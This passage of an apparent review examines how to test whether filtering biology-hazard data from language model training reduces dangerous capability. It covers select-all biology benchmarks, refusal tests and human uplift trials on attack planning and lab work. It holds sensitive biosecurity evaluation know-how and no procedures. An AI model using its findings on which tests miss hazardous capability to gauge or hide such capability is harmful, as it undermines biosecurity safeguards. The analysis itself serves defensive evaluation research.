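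### Selecting every true statement

Reflection AI's report on Beam uses the virology test and two others that SecureBio modelled on it. One covers routine molecular biology and the other covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the true ones. For example, a question might ask what a worker honeybee normally does:

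- (A) It stings intruders.
- (B) It makes wax.
- (C) It mates with drones.
- (D) It collects nectar.

The right answer is A, B and D. A model that selects only A and D scores zero, as does one that selects all four.

With *n* statements, there are 2^*n* possible selections. Random selection is therefore right 1 time in 16 with four statements (about 6%) and 1 time in 1,024 with ten (about 0.1%), compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. Finding one statement that looks right is no longer enough, because the model has to judge the others too. If it judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then

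accuracy = *p*^*n*

| Statements judged correctly | 4 statements | 6 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 26.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 53.1% | 34.9% |

Exact-match scoring could make a filter's effect much easier to see. If filtering lowered *p* from 90% to 80%, the score on questions with six statements would roughly halve. The score expected from chance is also lower. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP, only 8.7 points above chance, but nearly all of a 33.7% score on a select-all test would be above chance.

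However, the score understates partial knowledge. A model that judges 80% of statements correctly gets only about one in ten of the longest questions right, but could still be useful to someone who asks about one statement at a time. A model can also still use clues in the wording to do better than random selection, if it has learned that cautious statements tend to be true and sweeping ones false.

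### Beam's results

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models and ran every test three times.

| Test | Questions | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Virology, without images | 107 | 52% | 21.1% | Tied for 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| World-Class Biology, free-form | 96 | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

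The 33% and 31% references are levels that SecureBio says exceed the median expert's score, while the 14% reference is above the experts' mean. Experts answered only questions in their own fields, while each model answered every question. Beam's lead of 15.5 points in molecular biology is more than four times the standard error of its score, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

The ranks are much less certain. On the human-pathogen test, the top five models scored within one point of each other, while sampling error alone is about five points for each score. Running the same 100 questions three times does not reduce that error.

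World-Class Biology consists of research problems that require rare specialist knowledge. A model writes its own answer, and three models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) mark it against a guide that lists the required content and relevant scientific errors. The answer counts as correct if at least two graders accept it. All three graders also took the test, and they may be too generous to their own answers or to others written in a similar style, though the guide and the majority vote should limit this.

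Beam refused 4.9% of these questions. Excluding the refused questions raises its accuracy to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. If it had answered them all, its score would have been between 37.9% and 42.8%.

### Tasks with tools

Reflection AI also tested the models on two agentic tasks, each with ten DNA sequences. In the first, the model designs pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could then join. A program checks that the design meets all four requirements. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed (82.1%) and ranked eleventh. Beam and ten other models solved every sequence at least once. Scores that credit one success in three attempts therefore show a ceiling effect, because they are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well.

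The second task concerns the screening of DNA orders. The three models that mark the free-form answers also score each attempt at this task from zero to one. Beam averaged 27.9%, again ranking eleventh, but came fifth when Reflection AI counted only the best of its three attempts at each sequence. The best-of-three result matters more than the average only if a user could recognise the best attempt. Beam lost many points for proposing approaches that the marking guide did not include, so its score partly reflects how well the guide covered the possible approaches.

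Both tasks are closer to real work than an exam is, but neither includes laboratory work. Ten sequences are also too few to detect a modest effect of filtering. Filtering might not affect performance much anyway, because the first task relies heavily on general programming and the second allows web searches.

### Refusal tests measure something else

Beam's report also includes BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether a model refuses high-risk biology requests and answers harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such refusal tests from tests of knowledge, tests of applied ability and studies of whether a model helps people.

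A refusal test can rate a model that lacks hazardous knowledge as less safe than one that has it. BioTIER counts any real attempt to answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. A filtered model that tried to answer every dangerous request but wrote nonsense would therefore get the worst possible score on those prompts, while a fully informed model that always refused would get the best, even though people who download a model can remove its refusals.

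BioTIER's categories could still help developers design a filter. Marshall and colleagues sort subjects into three sets: a narrow one that developers should exclude from training data, a wider one that they should offer only to verified scientists, and a broad one of harmless biology that models should always discuss. Researchers could give prompts from each set to a filtered and an unfiltered model, neither trained to refuse, and have experts grade the answers for correctness. A well-aimed filter would make the answers much worse on the first set and barely change them on the third.

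### Where gpt-oss-120b ranks

gpt-oss-120b's rank depends heavily on the kind of test. In Reflection AI's results, it refused 61.3% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, the third-highest rate among the 13 models. It also came third on a set of conversations about biological weapons. But in a test where models had tools and a simulated user spent up to 15 turns steering them towards a harmful goal, it complied in 47.0% of cases and ranked twelfth. That test left out weapons and hacking, so the change of subject may account for some of the difference.

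Ability tests can also rank models differently than multiple-choice questions do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares gpt-oss-120b with three other open-weight models. gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (61.4%) but solved the most capture-the-flag exercises (11 of 40). Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the questions (70.5%) but solved the fewest exercises (seven). The difference of four exercises could easily be chance, but someone who saw only the question scores would have had no reason to suspect that gpt-oss-120b might be the better attacker.

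On Beam's select-all tests, the lowest score of any model was 43.2% in molecular biology and 48.3% on human pathogens. So gpt-oss-120b scored at least that high and beat both expert references, despite OpenAI's filter. These scores don't show that the filter failed, because nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Without the filter, it might have scored 50% on the pathogen questions, or 65%.

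Comparing gpt-oss-120b with Beam can't settle it either, even though Reflection AI describes no pretraining filter for biology. Beam has about four times as many parameters, came out the following year, and had different training data and practice in reasoning and tool use. Any of these differences could produce a gap larger than a filter's effect. Scores on the select-all tests also count refusals as errors, with no separate refusal rate. Meta found that gpt-oss refused 3–4% of the questions on two of Meta's own biology tests, which could matter when models are only a few points apart.

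### Good comparisons with easy tests, hard tests without comparisons

| Model | Unfiltered comparison | Main tests of the filtered subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' models | Yes | WMDP |
| O'Brien and colleagues' models | Yes | WMDP with and without options, and questions on research abstracts |
| Rathi and Radford's models | Yes, with medicine as the subject | Medical exams and written answers to consumer health questions |
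| gpt-oss-120b | None for the hazard filter | Written troubleshooting and long-form questions |
| Beam | None, and no biology filter described | Select-all questions, research problems and tasks with tools |

Developers and filtering researchers run different tests because they have different questions. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI were deciding whether to release a model, so they asked whether it would add to the dangerous abilities people could already get from other open-weight models. Those models are the right comparison for that decision, and training an unfiltered twin would be an expensive extra. Researchers who study filtering need the twin, but they can usually afford to train only models that would do badly on the harder tests.

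Select-all questions would be especially hard for small models. Suppose an unfiltered model judges 65% of statements correctly and a filtered one 55%, and each of 200 questions has six statements. Under exact-match scoring, the models would get about 15 and 6 questions right, a difference just over twice its standard error. Scoring all 1,200 statements separately would give 65% and 55%, a difference about five times its standard error if the statements are independent. The score expected from guessing would rise to 50%, but researchers could use the same questions on much weaker models.

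A company with a large filtered model could approximate an unfiltered comparison without training a second model from scratch. It could make two copies, continue pretraining one on the documents that the filter removed and the other on the same amount of ordinary text, and give both the troubleshooting tests. Wallace and colleagues mention that restoring the filtered documents might make gpt-oss more capable, but they did not try it. Text added at the end of training may affect a model differently from text mixed in throughout, so the first copy would not exactly match a model trained without the filter, but it would be a much closer match than o4-mini or Beam.

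## Trials in which people use a model and experts grade the work

Harder biology tests measure what a model can answer, but developers filter training data to limit what people can do with the model. The last step in the argument for filtering is that a model without hazardous knowledge gives an attacker little help. The most direct way to test this is to have people attempt a realistic task with the model and have experts grade their work.

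Such a trial measures uplift, so it needs a comparison group. Suppose 100 novices have to prepare a beehive for winter. Fifty can use the internet and a language model, and 30 of them succeed. The other 50 have only the internet, and 20 succeed. The success rates are 60% and 40%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The comparison is fair only if both groups do the same task in the same time and contain similar people. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average.

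To judge a filter, researchers would compare the uplift from two models, where each term below is a success rate:

effect of the filter = (unfiltered − internet only) − (filtered − internet only) = unfiltered − filtered

The internet-only group cancels out, but the trial still needs it. If the unfiltered model gives no uplift, the filter has nothing to remove.

### Ten people with Beam and ten with Kimi K3

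Reflection AI ran a small trial before it released Beam. An outside company recruited people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Aliases hid the models' identities. The participants had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using only their model for information.

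The company Nemesys Insights and outside experts wrote a marking guide with 14 weighted items. They left out several key items so that the guide itself would not be dangerous. One expert marked every plan. The items made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far through the sequence of stages the plan succeeded.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
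| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

The difference in means comes almost entirely from one person. Without the score of 56, the mean for Kimi K3 falls to 1.1.

A trial with ten people per group can detect only very large effects. If nobody in one group succeeds, at least five people in the other must succeed for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Ten failures out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, so a developer would learn almost nothing from that result about whether a model might help one novice in fifty.

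Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial could not measure uplift because it had no group working without a model. The many zeros suggest only that most participants did not get far in five hours with either model. The trial also could not measure the effect of a filter, because it compared two different models rather than filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

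Even a clear advantage for Kimi K3 would have been hard to explain. The two models scored within two points of each other on SecureBio's questions about virology and human pathogens, but Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts in the BioTIER refusal test, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Beam's users may have scored lower because the model declined to help them.

### Attack plans from 527 novices

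*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that Amazon ran with Nemesys Insights. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with three groups of 35 to 49 people in each domain. One group wrote a plan using the internet, then revised it on a second day with a pre-release language model. Another used only the internet, and the third used the model from the start.

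This design separates the model's help with writing a new plan from its help with improving an existing one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could come from the four extra hours of work.

In most domains, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues argue that people with no technical education can't act on a model's instructions, while experts don't need them. By that reasoning, many of the people in the Beam trial may have known too little for any model to help them much.

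Two technical experts and two experts on the operations of terrorists and criminals graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used a model. Facilitators had removed accidental clues, such as remarks about what the model had advised. If two grades were far apart, another expert graded the plan, so each plan was graded four to six times.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

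| Domain | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert level | Chance of successful delivery: technical experts | Chance of successful delivery: operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

The last two columns show average estimates for plans written or revised with the model. In the nuclear domain, "delivery" means moving stolen material to its destination.

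Only the radiological plans crossed the thresholds, and the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The rule requires improvement in both new and revised plans, but the only significant radiological gain that Gupta and colleagues describe is in the technical quality of new plans. Amazon still treated the result as a warning. It added training against requests for such plans and updated its content filters, after which the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

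On the chemical tasks, experts rated the model's teaching as expert level in 69% of cases, but the novices' plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. A high score for the model's own answers therefore did not predict how much it would help people. Perhaps novices could find equally good instructions online, or couldn't make use of better ones.

### How far the graders agreed

Gupta and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement between graders, but an extra expert joined only when two estimates of a likelihood differed by at least 30 percentage points. One expert could therefore give a plan a 5% chance of success and another 30% without an extra expert joining, even though the average estimates in the table are all between 7% and 25%.

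Random disagreement between graders doesn't bias the difference between groups, but it makes real differences harder to detect. If 40% of the variation in single grades comes from real differences between plans and the rest from the graders, a trial that averages two graders' scores needs 75% more plans than one with perfect grading to detect the same difference. A finding of no uplift is weaker evidence when nobody knows how noisy the grades are.

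Some of the disagreement was systematic, so averaging more grades from the same kind of expert wouldn't remove it. For biological plans, the operational experts' average estimate of the chance that the whole plan would work was more than three times the technical experts'. The two groups differed even more on the chance of mass casualties, which operational experts put at 19.6% and technical experts at 2.6%. Technical experts can presumably see laboratory problems that a specialist in terrorism would miss. For radiological plans, the two averages were almost equal.

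The Beam trial used a single grader, so nobody can tell how much its scores depended on that expert's judgement.

### From grades to likelihoods of success

Gupta and colleagues judged whether plans were reliable enough to be worrying by comparing the lower of the two experts' averages with the record of past plots. Plotters used an agent in 23 of 89 known biological plots, so the threshold for delivery was 26%. The biological plans averaged 7%, below the threshold. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots reached delivery, so the threshold was 7%, and the radiological plans exceeded it with an average of 23%.

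Oddly, this makes it easier for a plan to count as reliable where success has been rarer in the past. A plan with an 11% chance of success fails the test in chemistry, where the threshold is 55%, but would pass it in the radiological domain. Three cases are also a weak basis for a threshold, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

The choice of the lower average also matters. For mass casualties from biological attacks, the technical experts' average of 2.6% is below the 4% threshold, but the mean of the two groups' estimates would be about 11%.

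The estimates are doubtful as real probabilities. For chemical plans, the technical experts gave successful delivery and mass casualties the same average likelihood, 11%, as if every successful delivery would harm at least 100 people. Of the 214 chemical attacks in the historical record that went ahead, 11 (about 5%) harmed that many people. Part of the gap could be because the trial's plans all aimed at mass casualties, while many real plots did not. The grades are more useful for ranking plans than for estimating how often they would work.

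This comparison with history also does not measure uplift, because it uses only plans made with the model. Plans made with the internet alone might have crossed the same thresholds.

### A laboratory trial with little effect on completion

A written plan can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested the laboratory work itself in a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran. In the trial, 76 novices could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

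| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points (95% range) | Ratio of success rates (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The organisers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists conducted before the results came out. Their predictions were also too high, at 27% with models and 12% without.

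With so few successes, the conclusion depends on whether the effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The range for the difference excludes a gain near the 22 points that the organisers planned for, but the range for the ratio includes a doubling of a small chance of success, which might matter more to someone worried about rare attackers.

Other measures suggest modest help. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and 21 of them were reached by more people in the group with models than in the group without. Counting steps reduces the floor effect, much as partial credit does in a security exercise. When they pooled all the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

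The models had done much better on written tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a dish sterile, which is hard to convey in text.

### A larger gain on computer-based tasks

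In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Scale AI and SecureBio ran the trial with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The trial was only partly randomised, because the ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, to one condition.

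The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so in the beehive example, success rates of 60% and 40% have a ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25. In the trial, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is between three and four times the original rate.

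On SecureBio's virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On its human-pathogen questions, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Assisted novices beat the experts on both tests, but they often did worse than the models did alone:

| Questions | Experts with internet | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% |

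On molecular biology, the novices using the models did about half as well as the models alone. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model. Only ten people worked on the question sets, so these results depend heavily on how well those ten used the models.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the two trials as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials differed in more than whether the work was digital. Most of the computer-based tasks were the same kind of question that the models already answered well, so a novice could gain a lot by copying the model's answer, and a high score on a question set predicts uplift best on tasks of this kind.

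One of the eight sets was a long exercise in planning virology work, and models made no clear difference to the results. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect this left the models less to contribute. Similarly, a passage in the prompt made up for most of what filtering had removed from the *Deep Ignorance* models. Only about 15 people did the virology exercise, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a filter may matter less to users who already have the right document.

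### What the trials miss

Even the laboratory trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, so participants didn't have to obtain them. It also split the work into separate tasks that never produced anything dangerous, so nobody had to carry one product through from start to finish.

The participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. A determined attacker might practise for months, but people who used the models more did not do significantly better, so practice alone may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can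 judge the answers.

The models available to participants can change during a trial. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 in the fifth week or later, and Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The results apply to models from 2025, and later models score higher on the same virology questions.

Machines may also do some of the manual work. In three laboratory checks reported in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions that an OpenAI model had written. A trial in which novices do everything by hand would not measure this help.

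### A trial that could judge a filter

A trial of a filter would need five groups of similar novices:

| Group | Model | Internet search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes |
| 2 | Unfiltered | No |
| 3 | Filtered | No |
| 4 | Unfiltered | Yes |
| 5 | Filtered | Yes |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 shows how much the missing knowledge matters to people who have only the model, and comparing groups 4 and 5 shows how much of that effect remains when people can look things up. Comparing groups 4 and 5 with group 1 shows whether either model adds anything to a search engine.

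Both models would need the same conversational training and no training to refuse requests. At least two experts should grade each piece of work independently, without knowing which model its author used, and the researchers should report how often the experts agree. Graders may be able to tell which model was used if the filtered one writes oddly about the subject. Asking them to guess the model after grading would show whether they could tell.

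Researchers can make laboratory trials safe by using a harmless substitute task, but a well-aimed hazard filter would leave text about that task in the training data. The filtered model could then help as much as the unfiltered one, and the filter would look useless even if it had removed everything dangerous. Researchers could instead test whether filtering can reduce uplift in principle by filtering out the harmless subject itself, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. They could also test a particular hazard filter without laboratory work by grading written plans on the real subject under tight security.

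The trial would also have to be large. Suppose success rates were 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with the unfiltered model, as Active Site had planned for, and the filter halved the uplift. The filtered model's users would then succeed 29.6% of the time. With the same statistical test and 90% chance of detecting the filter's effect, the trial would need about 330 people in each group, compared with about 75 in Active Site's plan. At Active Site's cost per person, two such groups would cost about $8 million. Having each novice do several tasks with different models, or counting intermediate steps, would reduce the number of people needed. Marshall and colleagues conclude that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

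More money would not solve the problem for the models that researchers have filtered. The *Deep Ignorance* models have no conversational training and are far smaller than Beam, and even with Beam, nine of ten users scored zero. The best commercial models of mid-2025 did not measurably increase completion of the laboratory tasks. A small research model, filtered or not, would probably help novices less than a search engine does. Groups 2 and 3 would then both score near zero, and groups 4 and 5 would do about as well as group 1, so the filter would appear to make no difference regardless of what it had removed.
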